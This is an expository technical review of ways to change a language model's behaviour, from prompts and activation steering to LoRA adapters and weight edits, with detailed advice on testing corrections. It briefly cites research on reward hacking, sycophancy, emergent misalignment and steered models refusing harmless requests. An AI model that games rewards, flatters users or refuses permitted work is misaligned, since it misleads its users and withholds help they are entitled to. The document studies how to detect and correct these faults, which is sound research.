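# Changing a language model's behaviour, from runtime steering to permanent weight edits: invasiveness, durability and side effects

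## Where a language model can be changed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues, one small piece at a time. After a model is trained, people find faults in it, such as asking a question that the request already answered, refusing a harmless request, or repeating an outdated fact. Training is so expensive that starting again from scratch is rarely an option. Engineers instead change the input text, the numbers that the model computes while it runs, or the numbers stored in its file. People commonly rank these changes from mild to severe. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) reports one such ranking from recent literature, a "parametric continuum" that runs from volatile prompts through transient activation vectors to rigid weights. Whether all the methods fit on a single scale depends on which part of the model each one changes,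 so this section describes those parts first.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of similar layers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through the layers, of which GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 and Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with public weights, has 32. After the last layer, a matrix turns the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token. The software uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

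Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the description of a layer that most later work on steering uses. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network). Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector that comes in. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write as two sums, here without the normalisation steps:

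x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running vector x is the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. What a block adds stays there unless a later block cancels it. The same is true of a vector that an engineer adds, which every later layer receives as part of its input. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene, and *MetaSteer* (2026) names it as the most common site for steering. It also makes precise changes harder, because one addition can disturb many later computations.

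Two weight matrices in each layer write to the residual stream: the attention block's output matrix, W_O, and the MLP block's output matrix, W_out (some papers call it the down-projection). Each MLP neuron has its own column in W_out, and the stronger the neuron's activation, the more of that column goes into the stream. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) reports 9,216 of these neurons per layer in Qwen3.5-4B, or nearly 295,000 in all.

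The matrices are weights. Training sets them, the model's file stores them, and they are the same for every user and every input. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token, afresh for each input. Changing a weight therefore affects every later run, whereas a change to an activation lasts only as long as a program keeps making it for each token. Researchers have found that many concepts and behaviours correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space, a unit vector along which activations differ when the concept is present. Most of the methods below that act on activations depend on such directions.

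### The interventions, from the prompt inwards

The least invasive correction leaves the model unchanged and rewrites either the prompt or the scaffold, the software that assembles the prompt and handles the reply. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, point out that such methods need access only to the model's input, so they work through a company's API as well as on one's own machine. Restoring the old prompt or code undoes the correction. Changing the scaffold can fix even a fault that seems to come from the model itself. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing actions, and found three that repeated a question the user had already answered, at rates between 45 and 67 per cent. The fault disappeared once the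 scaffold showed the agent its own previous question.

Steering acts inside the model while it runs. A hook, a short piece of code attached to a layer, replaces the activation x with x + s·v, where v is the direction and s the steering strength. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) obtained their steering vectors by running a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The weights don't change, so removing the hook restores the original model exactly. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which is harder to get than the access needed for prompting. Si and colleagues restrict internal methods to models with open weights, which is correct for outsiders, but a company can also steer its own closed model.

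A fixed steering vector changes the model's activations on every input, including those where the fault would not have appeared. Gated steering adds a gate, a rule or small learned function that controls whether to steer, or how strongly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes a coarse gate that compares the model's state on the prompt with a condition direction and, if the similarity crosses a threshold, keeps steering on for the whole reply. The gate in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) is finer, computing a strength at each layer from the current activation. Training adjusts only this gate and leaves the model and the directions frozen. Gated steering needs the same access as plain steering and is removed the same way, but it also needs examples for setting or training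 the gate.

An adapter is a small set of trained parameters that an engineer adds to a frozen model. One design, described in *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (2025), inserts small extra layers into each transformer block. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the existing layers and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to an existing weight matrix W₀, so the model computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) train only B and A. A 12,288 × 12,288 weight matrix in GPT-3 holds about 151 million numbers. With a rank of 4, meaning that B has four columns and A has four rows, the two thin matrices together hold 98,304. Training them requires the model's weights, hardware to compute gradients through the model, and examples of the wanted behaviour. An engineer can remove an adapter by detaching it, unless someone has merged it by storing W₀ + BA in place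 of W₀. A merged adapter can still be removed by subtracting BA if someone kept B and A.

A targeted weight edit permanently changes chosen weights and leaves the rest alone. ROME, a much-cited example, rewrites facts. According to *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models*, ROME finds a middle layer where the representation of the subject carries the fact, then computes a rank-one update (one column multiplied by one row) to a weight matrix there, so that the model produces the new association. The editor needs write access to the weights and usually also needs to see the activations to choose where to edit. The edit leaves no separate part to detach, so undoing it means restoring the matrix from a saved copy or subtracting a recorded update. Even if nobody undoes the edit, it may lose its effect when training continues. Weight editing also overlaps with steering, since *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan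 and colleagues, 2026) turns steering vectors into rank-one weight edits.

Hu and colleagues published LoRA in 2021 as an alternative to full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter and so produced another 175 billion parameters to store for each task when applied to GPT-3. Inserting adapter layers was already an option, but they made the model slower. Meng and colleagues published ROME in 2022, and Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023. Earlier work had used gradient descent to search for steering vectors, but activation addition needed no optimisation and as few as one pair of prompts.

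### What "invasive" can mean

Calling one method more invasive than another can refer to its size (how many parameters differ afterwards), its reach (how many inputs the change affects) or its reversibility (how easily the old model can be restored). Moving from prompts to weights generally makes a change harder to reverse, but it doesn't necessarily increase the change's size or reach.

A small, reversible change to a model can still have wide effects on its behaviour. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) reports an adapter trained on a single spatial-reasoning task, about frames of reference. The adapter was a modest change in size, and detaching it restores the original model. With it attached, the model answered all 128 questions on that task correctly in each of three runs. But when the experimenters tested it on StepGame, a different spatial task, it answered every question with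 the template of the task it had learned, and in one run it got only 12 out of 200 right. When they trained an adapter on both tasks together, the model scored 191, 186 and 190 out of 200 on StepGame and missed only one answer on the first task across three runs. The form of the intervention was the same in both cases, so the damage came from what the training examples covered.

Steering can have the same reach without changing the weights. In a public demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), Anthropic strengthened one internal feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic distinguished this from both a system prompt and fine-tuning. Willison (2024), in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, found that the bridge was likely to turn up in the answer to any question. When asked for names for a pet pelican, the model suggested "Golden Gate" first. The demonstration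 ran for 24 hours.

Even the size of a change depends on how it is measured. In the LoRA example above, training sets only 98,304 numbers, but merging the adapter may change practically all of the matrix's 151 million entries. A rank-one edit can also change every entry of its matrix and still have no effect on an input whose activation has no component along the edit's row vector. By contrast, *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* describes a method that changes no weights and only one of those 295,000 neuron activations, but changes it at every token. At a dose of 0.3, the vector this neuron adds to the residual stream is 30 per cent as long as a typical stream vector at that layer.

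Side effects, or unintended changes in behaviour, do not follow the continuum either. Si and colleagues applied eight training-free methods to four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Methods that altered only the input, which are the easiest to withdraw, tended to reduce unsafe replies but could also make the models less truthful, more biased and more inclined to refuse harmless requests. Methods that altered activations or weights did better on truthfulness and bias but often made the models somewhat less useful in general.

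### Eight criteria, and what the ratings rest on

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare methods on eight criteria instead of a single scale. Reliability is stable behaviour across repeated trials and varied input within the intended domain. Generalisation is how well the adjustment carries over to settings absent from training. Specificity is targeted improvement with little effect on unrelated behaviour. Compute efficiency covers the computation needed for training and the effect on running speed, and data efficiency is how well a method works with few or noisy examples. Composability is whether several adaptations can work together without harmful interactions, and usability is how easy a method is to apply and evaluate. Reversibility is how far one can undo or adjust the adaptation without lasting side effects on the model.

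There is no criterion for size. Reversibility means the same as above. Specificity is similar to reach but stricter, because it concerns only behaviour that should not have changed. In the ratings below, a plus means the literature commonly demonstrates the property, a minus means it systematically reports a limitation or drawback, and a zero means the evidence is mixed, thin or dependent on the task.

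| Method | Specificity | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, including examples in the prompt | 0 | + |
| Full fine-tuning; reinforcement learning from human feedback | − | − |
| Adapter layers | 0 | + |
| Soft prompts (trained vectors placed before the input) | 0 | + |
| LoRA | 0 | + |
| Steering (three families of methods) | + | + |

Ostermann and colleagues based these ratings on published results, not new experiments, and call them "indicative rather than definitive". Full fine-tuning is the only weight change in their table with a minus for reversibility, and it is also the largest, so a reader could easily conclude that larger changes are more permanent. The table has no row for targeted weight edits, so it lacks a small permanent change that would test this conclusion.

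The evidence behind steering's plus for specificity is uneven. Steering with vectors derived from differences between prompts has a measured loss of 2 to 4 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. For steering trained by optimisation, the stated reason is that researchers can choose the layers and token positions at which to intervene. That lets them control where a change enters the model, but it isn't evidence of where the effects end up. A model that mentions a bridge in its answers about pelicans, for example, would probably not earn a plus for specificity. Ostermann and colleagues list entangled representations, where pushing on one attribute moves others, among the open problems of steering.

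Anyone who has kept the original model file can reverse full fine-tuning by loading that file again, although the method's minus on reversibility is based on the claim that going back requires retraining from the base model. Reversal is harder once other people have downloaded the altered weights, and a merged adapter or a targeted edit is then no easier to recall than a full fine-tune.

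## How to test a correction

Published ratings describe methods in general, so checking whether a particular correction has worked on a particular model requires an experiment on that model. Suppose the model asks users for details they have already given. The target effect is how much rarer the correction makes these questions. Retention is how well the correction preserves the correct behaviour closest to the fault, which here is asking for details that really are missing. The experiment should also measure general capability, meaning whether the model is still as good at unrelated tasks, and quality of free text, meaning whether its replies still read as well. These four measurements apply equally to a steering vector, an adapter and a weight edit.

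### The test, step by step

Testing a correction starts with measuring the unchanged model in the exact form people will use. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered models that had been compressed to save memory. Before any steering, a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B solved 36.5 per cent of the school maths problems in GSM8K, while the uncompressed model solved 54.5 per cent. Anyone who compared a steered 4-bit copy with the uncompressed model would wrongly blame steering for the 18-point drop caused by compression.

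A baseline run can also expose bugs in the test software. *Compared to What?* (2026), a study of methods for making models forget facts, describes a bug that produced no error message. The software padded short prompts to process them in batches, and GPT-2 then read them at the wrong positions. For one prompt, GPT-2 gave the correct answer a probability of 99.9 per cent when the prompt was run alone and 2 per cent when it was run in a padded batch.

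The baseline run also shows whether there are enough cases to test. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, required at least 30 errors of the kind they wanted to correct and at least 30 correct decisions for comparison. They dropped one model because it had only 29 correct decisions.

The next step is to set the pass and fail thresholds before anyone has seen a result, because someone who set them afterwards could choose which method wins. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), for example, reports the largest effect each steering method achieves while a judge still rates both fluency and adherence to the prompt above 85 out of 100. The paper describes the choice of 85 as arbitrary and repeats the analysis at six thresholds. In its emotion tests, which measure effects as percentage increases, raising the threshold from 75 to 90 reduced the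 effects of two strong methods by 91 and 94 percentage points and left that of a weak one unchanged.

The third step is to pick the layer and strength using one set of examples while keeping another set untouched. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for four models and seven behaviours. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Raj computed the direction from 900 examples, chose the settings on another 300 and kept a last 300 for the final test. Raj first tried every layer at strengths of −1 and +1, then nine layers around the best one at nine strengths from −2 to +2. At the best layer, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect that kept the loss on each of three capability benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The limit applied to the larger-loss end of the 95 per cent interval, so a small measured loss was not enough to qualify.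 Zero strength was also an option, and it was chosen in 32 of 56 cases under the 1-point limit.

After that, the settings stay fixed and the final test runs once. Choosing the best of many settings favours those that got lucky on the selection examples, and only new examples can show how much luck contributed. In Raj's study, luck mostly affected the capability scores. Of the 24 non-zero settings chosen under the 1-point budget, 23 still had the intended effect on new examples, but only 9 also stayed within the budget. With a 3-point budget, 40 of 55 passed both tests. Raj notes that some failures at 1 point may reflect wide intervals instead of real damage. If a setting fails and another is tried on the same examples, those examples become selection examples, and the next final test needs new ones.

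A correction that passes is then tested on inputs unlike those used to build it. Raj computed sycophancy directions from questions about language-processing research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. Behaviour changed as intended in 14 of 16 conditions. But among the nine conditions with a clear effect on familiar questions, the median kept only 46.5 per cent of that effect on unfamiliar ones. For the model that asks needless questions, suitable inputs would include longer conversations, other languages and requests that state the detail indirectly. If the model is trained again, the whole test needs to be repeated afterwards.

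### Where the changed decisions go

The usual measure of target effect is net gain, the number of errors corrected minus the number of correct decisions broken. Li and Li show that this measure can hide relevant information. They studied models that must choose between calling a tool, asking the user for missing information, answering directly and declining. On a test set of 548 requests, Qwen3-8B called a tool for 87 requests that it should have declined. Li and Li tried two corrections, both controlled by the same gate. One added a steering vector inside the model. The other shifted the model's scores for the possible actions without changing its activations.

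| Outcome on Qwen3-8B | Activation steering | Output-score shift |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 87 errors: moved to the right action | 38 | 37 |
| Of the 87 errors: moved to another wrong action | 14 | 21 |
| Of the 87 errors: unchanged | 35 | 29 |
| Errors of other kinds corrected | 2 | 4 |
| Correct decisions broken | 0 | 2 |
| Net gain | +40 | +39 |

The two corrections have practically equal net gain. However, 27 per cent of the errors that steering moved ended at another wrong action, compared with 36 per cent for the score shift. This difference is only suggestive, because a paired test gave p = 0.189 and Li and Li had not planned the comparison in advance. Net gain does not change when a decision moves from one wrong action to another, so it cannot reveal a difference of this kind, however large.

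Net gain can also hide damage, because it subtracts breakages from repairs. On Phi-3.5-mini, steering had a net gain of +55, from 107 repairs and 52 breakages. The gate had let the steering act on 93 decisions that were already correct, and the 52 that broke were 56 per cent of those, or 20 per cent of all 264 correct decisions in the test set. A report on a gated correction should give both percentages, because the 20 per cent estimates the damage across all correct decisions and the 56 per cent estimates the risk to a correct decision once the gate has opened.

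### Retention, capability and written text

A retention test needs inputs that resemble the ones that trigger the fault but call for the old behaviour. For the needless questions, these are requests that leave out the detail, so the model should ask for it. A correction that stopped the model from asking any questions would have a perfect target effect but no retention.

*IWIBench* (2026), a benchmark for weight edits, includes only items that the unedited model answered correctly and reports the share that the edited model still answers correctly, so new successes cannot offset lost ones. Some items test general skills, such as arithmetic and exact copying. Others test behaviour close to the edit. After a change to one fact, for example, they cover other attributes of the same entity and neighbouring entities. A third group tests whether explicit instructions still override the new default,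 such as when a user wants prose from a model edited to reply in JSON, a data format. The overall figure pools all three groups, so many easy general items could hide damage close to the edit. *IWIBench* therefore also reports the nearby items and the overrides separately.

General capability is easier to measure because standard benchmarks exist, but a stable score on them does not rule out other changes. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examined steering during fine-tuning, which is meant to stop a model from acquiring an unwanted trait. Scores on MMLU and on a measure of coherence barely changed. But steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 points on all three models, far more than it reduced hallucination. That drop may be welcome, but it was not the aim, and steering against sycophancy changed the same rate in different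 directions on different models. Capability tests should be accompanied by safety tests, including whether the model now refuses harmless requests.

A person or an automatic judge has to read free text to evaluate it. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) used a language model and a human annotator as judges and found 15 features of discourse that steering changed unintentionally. A simpler failure is a reply that never ends. Raj let steered models write up to 4,096 tokens, and 12 of 288 sets of replies still contained one. Bhandari and Wade sensibly count unfinished answers as wrong, because leaving them out would remove the worst damage from the average.

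Testers should hide from the automated judge which replies come from the corrected model, and have people check a sample of its scores. Raj hid the model and the condition from the judge but did not compare its scores with human ones. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared judge and human scores on 180 replies and found a correlation of 0.93.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

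Multiple-choice benchmarks are popular because they are easy to score, but they can miss damage to written answers, partly because steering acts fewer times on a multiple-choice answer. In Bhandari and Wade's set-up, a hook steers only the last token position at each step. A multiple-choice answer takes one step, whereas a written answer takes hundreds, and steering at each one affects the text that later steps build on. MMLU accuracy accordingly stayed flat at every strength they tried with this set-up. When they steered all token positions in the prompt, accuracy fell from 80 to 36 per cent. The benchmark could therefore register damage, but the usual way of running it hardly exposed the model to the steering. Bhandari and Wade switched to GSM8K with written solutions as their main test of capability.

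Multiple-choice scoring can also hide damage. A typical scorer picks the answer letter with the highest probability, even if the model would never write any of the letters. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a model that was supposed to forget knowledge about cyberattacks. On 100 questions, the altered model chose the right letter 27 times, close to the 25 expected from guessing, which looks like successful forgetting. When it had to write its answers, it left 91 blank, including 24 of the 27 it had scored as correct. The answer letters' typical share of the probability had dropped from 98 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The model had largely stopped answering, and the multiple-choice score alone could not be used to tell this apart from forgetting.

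In Raj's November 2026 study, steering settings that had stayed within a 3-point budget for lost accuracy on three benchmarks with fixed answer options lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution. Damage is also harder to define when there is no answer key. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) counts how many answers to harmless requests an edit changes. A standard method changed 44 per cent of them on one small model, although a changed answer isn't necessarily worse.

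The target effect has the same problem. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* applied published steering directions to two models and found that the refusal direction had a large effect on multiple-choice answers and none on open-ended replies, while the sycophancy direction did the opposite. Hallucination rose in both formats, whereas in Raj's written tests steering in either direction raised it slightly. Because results depend so much on format and set-up, a correction should be tested in the format that users will see.

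### Controls

A control shows what would have happened without the part of the correction that is supposed to cause the change. The easiest control is to run the model with the hook in place and its strength set to zero. The outputs should match the unchanged model's exactly, and if they don't, the software has a fault.

For steering, the main control is a random direction that moves the activation by the same distance. This control is needed because almost any disturbance corrects some wrong answers on a test set rich in errors. When Li and Li steered Mistral-7B, they recorded a net gain of 12, but random directions of the same length averaged 29, and 17 of 20 did at least as well as the chosen direction. These figures, which come from secondary records, give no reason to credit the chosen direction for the gain. On Qwen3-8B, by contrast, none of 59 random directions matched the chosen one.

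Two changes of the same size may disturb a model by different amounts, since it may be more sensitive to some directions than to others. Raj added a stricter control by scaling each random direction until it changed next-token predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. Another control kept the example pairs but randomly swapped which example in each pair counted as showing the behaviour. On average, the real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124, while the change under all three kinds of control was near zero.

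Random controls help to interpret side effects too. In the study of forgetting, a control that added Gaussian noise at the same strength as the selected change left 90 of the 100 written answers empty, almost the same number as the selected change did. The empty answers are therefore weak evidence that the method found the right knowledge to remove.

In the prompt-only baseline, testers ask the unchanged model in plain words for the behaviour the correction is meant to produce. If this works as well as the correction and has fewer side effects, there is little reason to alter the model. Testers should put as much effort into the prompt as into the correction, tuning its wording on the selection examples and freezing it before the final test. AxBench, a benchmark of 500 steering targets, compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning, but *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports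 that AxBench checks for side effects only in fluency and instruction following.

The control for a trained method uses the same data without the targeting. If an engineer trains three layers because an analysis suggested that the fault arises there, the control is to train three randomly chosen layers on the same examples for the same number of steps. An ordinary adapter across all layers is a useful second comparison. If these do equally well, training on the examples fixed the fault, and the analysis of its location did not improve the result. For a gate, the control is the same steering with the gate always open.

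Each control should go through all four measurements. Side effects are easiest to compare when the methods change the target behaviour equally, which is how Bhandari and Wade compare compressed and uncompressed models. Otherwise, a method that barely affects the fault will seem free of side effects.

### A readable signal is not a lever

Many corrections begin with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a behaviour from a model's activations. If a probe accurately predicts when the model will ask a needless question, the activations contain information about that behaviour. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction may still not prevent the questions, because a direction can predict a behaviour without causing it.

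The probe may have learned something that merely accompanies the fault. For example, if the fault is asking needless questions, and most of those in the probe's training examples follow long requests, the probe can succeed by detecting length. It may also detect a trace of a decision that an earlier layer has already made, or a direction that later layers hardly use. In each case the probe is accurate, but steering along its direction does little to change the behaviour.

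Li and Li found this gap in Qwen2.5-7B. Their probes separated errors from correct decisions about equally well at layers 16 to 22, scoring about 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But steering had a net gain of +13 on the selection examples at layer 16 and +46 at layer 20, a difference the probe scores did not predict. This analysis was exploratory and covered only one model, but its result is consistent with the reasoning above.

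A model may retain information that a probe cannot detect. *Compared to What?* used probes to check whether models had lost facts after procedures meant to remove them. The probes indicated that the facts were gone, but a test of how readily the models relearned them indicated that they were still there.

To test for causation, an engineer has to change the activation and watch the behaviour. Adding the vector should change the behaviour more than adding random vectors of the same length does, and adding the reversed vector should not produce the same correction. On Qwen3-4B, Li and Li's vector changed the action in 64 of 124 errors, and the reversed vector changed none. A probe that fails this test may still be useful in a gate that decides when to intervene, because that decision requires only prediction.

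### How many test items are enough

Suppose that the unchanged model answers 84 per cent of test items correctly. With n items, the standard error of this figure, roughly its typical error due to chance, is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / n).

If a model scores 84 per cent on 50 items, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 94 per cent. Fifty items are therefore too few to reliably detect a 5-point loss. An interval of plus or minus 2 points requires 0.84 × 0.16 × (1.96 / 0.02)² items, or about 1,300, and plus or minus 1 point requires about 5,200.

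Giving both versions of the model the same items makes the comparison sharper. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, show no difference and add little noise, whereas with separate sets one version may simply draw easier questions. If b is the share of items that the correction breaks and c the share that it repairs, the change in accuracy is c − b, with a standard error of

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n).

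Suppose the correction changes 6 per cent of the answers from right to wrong and 1 per cent from wrong to right, a loss of 5 percentage points. If both versions of the model answer the same 50 items, the standard error of the loss is 3.7 points, compared with 7.8 if each version answers a separate set of 50. Detecting the loss in four tests out of five requires about 210 shared items, or about 940 per version with separate sets. The advantage of sharing items shrinks as more answers change. If the correction makes 15 per cent of the answers wrong and fixes 10 per cent, the loss is the same, but the standard error on 50 shared items is 7.0 points.

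A paired test can still have too few items to detect a real change. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired right-or-wrong answers, uses only the items whose result changed. If five get worse and none gets better, p is 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A statistically significant fall therefore requires at least six items to get worse, which is a loss of 12 percentage points on a 50-item test. Raj's GSM8K test had 64 items per condition, and only 14 of 56 conditions showed a statistically supported fall. The average fall of 10 percentage points suggests that steering did real damage overall, but the test was too small to establish whether it did in most individual settings.

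A report that a correction did no damage should also say how many cases were tested. On Qwen3-8B, Li and Li's steering broke none of the six correct decisions it touched, but the true rate of breakage could still be as high as 39 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. It would take 59 touched decisions with no breakages to bring that limit below 5 per cent.

When a model picks its tokens at random, its answers vary from run to run. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) handles this by giving the original and edited models the same problems with the same random seed, the number that starts the random choices. For one model, it added a paired test, fixed in advance, with 490 further problems and eight answers to each. Eight answers to a problem reduce the noise in that problem's result but don't count as eight independent problems, so the analysis should treat the problem as the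 unit.

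## Steering activations while the model runs

Steering needs the least preparation of the corrections that act inside a model, because an engineer only has to find a direction, a layer and a strength.

### From contrasting prompts to a direction

The most common recipe starts with pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. For the model that asks needless questions, both texts in a pair could contain the same request, followed in one by a needless question and in the other by the start of a proper answer. The engineer runs the model on all the texts and records the activation at one layer, often at the last token. Averaging each group separately gives μ₊, the mean activation with the behaviour, and μ₋, the mean without it. The difference of means, divided by its own length, is the direction:

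d = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Averaging tends to cancel differences that vary from pair to pair, but it keeps any difference that accompanies the behaviour in every pair, such as a difference in length.

The method can work with very little data. Turner and colleagues used a single pair, the word "weddings" and a blank, to make GPT-2-XL write about weddings. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* uses 72 pairs per concept, but reports that difference-of-means vectors keep a relatively large part of their effect with only a few examples.

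Dividing the steering vector by its length makes the strength α a distance in activation space. Turner and colleagues instead multiply the raw difference by a coefficient, usually below 15, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives strengths as fractions of the typical activation size at the layer being steered. A strength reported in a paper is therefore hard to interpret without its unit.

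Finding the best layer to steer requires testing a range of layers. Steering with the wedding vector already worked at the first of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers. Its success rate peaked above 90 per cent at layer 6, compared with about 2 per cent without steering, and then declined. Other vectors work best near the middle of a model. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) test every second layer between 25 and 80 per cent of the model's depth.

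At each layer, the engineer also tries several strengths. Siu and colleagues use whole numbers from −3 to 3 for methods that add a vector. They discard any setting that changes the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* tries 15 strengths and keeps the highest with an incoherence score of at most 10 per cent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual practice as ad hoc tuning, which is fair because both limits are conventions.

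### Adding an offset or removing a component

Once d is known, there are two ways to use it. Adding an offset moves the activation h by a fixed distance:

h′ = h + αd

Removing a component takes out whatever part of h lies along d:

h′ = h − d(dᵀh)

The dot product dᵀh is the size of h's component along d. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to compare removal with an offset. Let d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let h = (2, 1) be an activation that leads to the fault. Its component along d is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Removal subtracts 2d = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). An offset with α = −2 subtracts the same vector, so the result is identical for this activation.

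Now let h = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along d because 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Removing that component changes nothing. The offset still subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and produces (−0.4, −2.2), whose component along d is −2. This activation needed no correction, but the offset pushed it as far in the negative direction along d as the faulty activation was in the positive direction.

An offset can therefore cause side effects even in activations that needed no correction. It can also correct too little. For example, subtracting 2 from a component of 4 still leaves 2. Removal subtracts whatever component each activation has, so its side effects should be smaller where that component is naturally close to zero.

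That condition often fails, because ordinary activations can have a sizeable component along d, and later layers may use it. Suppose that activations without the fault have an average component of 0.5. Setting it to zero would then take healthy activations away from their normal value. A variant that Siu and colleagues call ACE sets the component to the fault-free average instead:

h′ = h − d(dᵀh) + d(dᵀμ₋)

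In the example, both activations end up at (1.1, −0.2). This avoids the shift on average but still erases any differences between inputs along d.

Removal can suppress a behaviour but cannot strengthen one, and engineers cannot adjust how strongly it acts. Later blocks can write the component back into the residual stream, which is a reason to repeat the removal at every layer, as one method in *SteeringSafety* does. Engineers can also write removal into the weights, which a later section explains.

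### Why too much strength ruins the text

Stronger steering usually increases the intended behaviour only up to a point. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 on a range of personas and used automatic judges to score the replies. The intended trait became stronger at first, peaked at a low to moderate strength and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. Only a minority of traits, mostly matters of format or style, benefited from stronger steering.

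Part of the reason is that each block in most current transformers reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream, so the direction of the stream vector matters much more than its length. Rescaled to length 1, the two activations in the example are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.80, −0.60), which are clearly different. Adding 20d to each original activation gives (14, 17) and (12.8, 15.4), which both rescale to (0.64, 0.77) to two decimal places. Nearly all the difference between the two tokens is gone, so later layers have little besides the offset to work with.

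*Why Steering Works* (2026) offers a more general explanation. Activations from normal text seem to concentrate in a small region of activation space, and the later layers have been trained only on that region. A large offset moves activations outside it, where the later layers are more likely to process them incorrectly. The paper assumes this and models the damage with a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as steering gets stronger. It does not establish the region's shape.

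Steering can severely damage the text a model writes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B at layers 0 to 15, and one reply at a strength of 3 opened with the same marker four times. Other failed replies were almost empty, which can look like a success because an empty reply contains no needless questions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) links the damage to how far steering moves the activations. On Qwen3.6-27B, uniform steering moved them steadily further as the strength rose, and a judge found that coherence declined. Two alternative methods moved them much less.

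### How large an effective push is

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested whether steering recreates the state that a model normally reaches when it behaves as intended. If it does, a push of about the natural size should be enough. The paper used function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. Each prompt gave ten worked examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a query. A shuffled version paired the same words with the wrong translations, so the examples no longer showed the task. The test was whether steering could restore the right answer on the shuffled prompt.

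For each of 64 new prompts per model, Shih and colleagues measured how far apart the correct and shuffled versions were at the steering layer. The median distance was 2.74 in Qwen, which had to put verbs into the past tense, and 0.78 in Llama, which had to translate. The steering vectors that worked had lengths of 210.80 and 20.22, or 77 and 26 times the natural change. (The comparison is with the difference between two activations, not with the length of a whole activation.)

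The effects below are compared with those of copying the correct prompt's activations into the shuffled run at the last token, in the steering layer and every later layer. This copying produced the right answer on all 64 prompts.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activations copied at all layers from the steering layer on | 100% | 100% |
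| Correct activation copied at the steering layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector at its working length | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector cut to the natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Copying even the model's own activation at a single layer had almost no effect, so the steering vector cannot have worked by recreating that activation there. Shih and colleagues also added the vector and then subtracted it at a later layer. When they subtracted it early, the task-specific effect disappeared. This suggests that the vector has to persist through many layers and does not quickly switch the model into a new state.

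The choice of direction mattered more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, four other directions of the same length had effects between −32 and 9 per cent. In Qwen, three other directions taken from real activations or tasks had effects of 61 to 67 per cent, more than the intended vector, while a random direction reached 18 per cent. Testing Qwen with only random directions would have made the intended vector look much more specific than it was.

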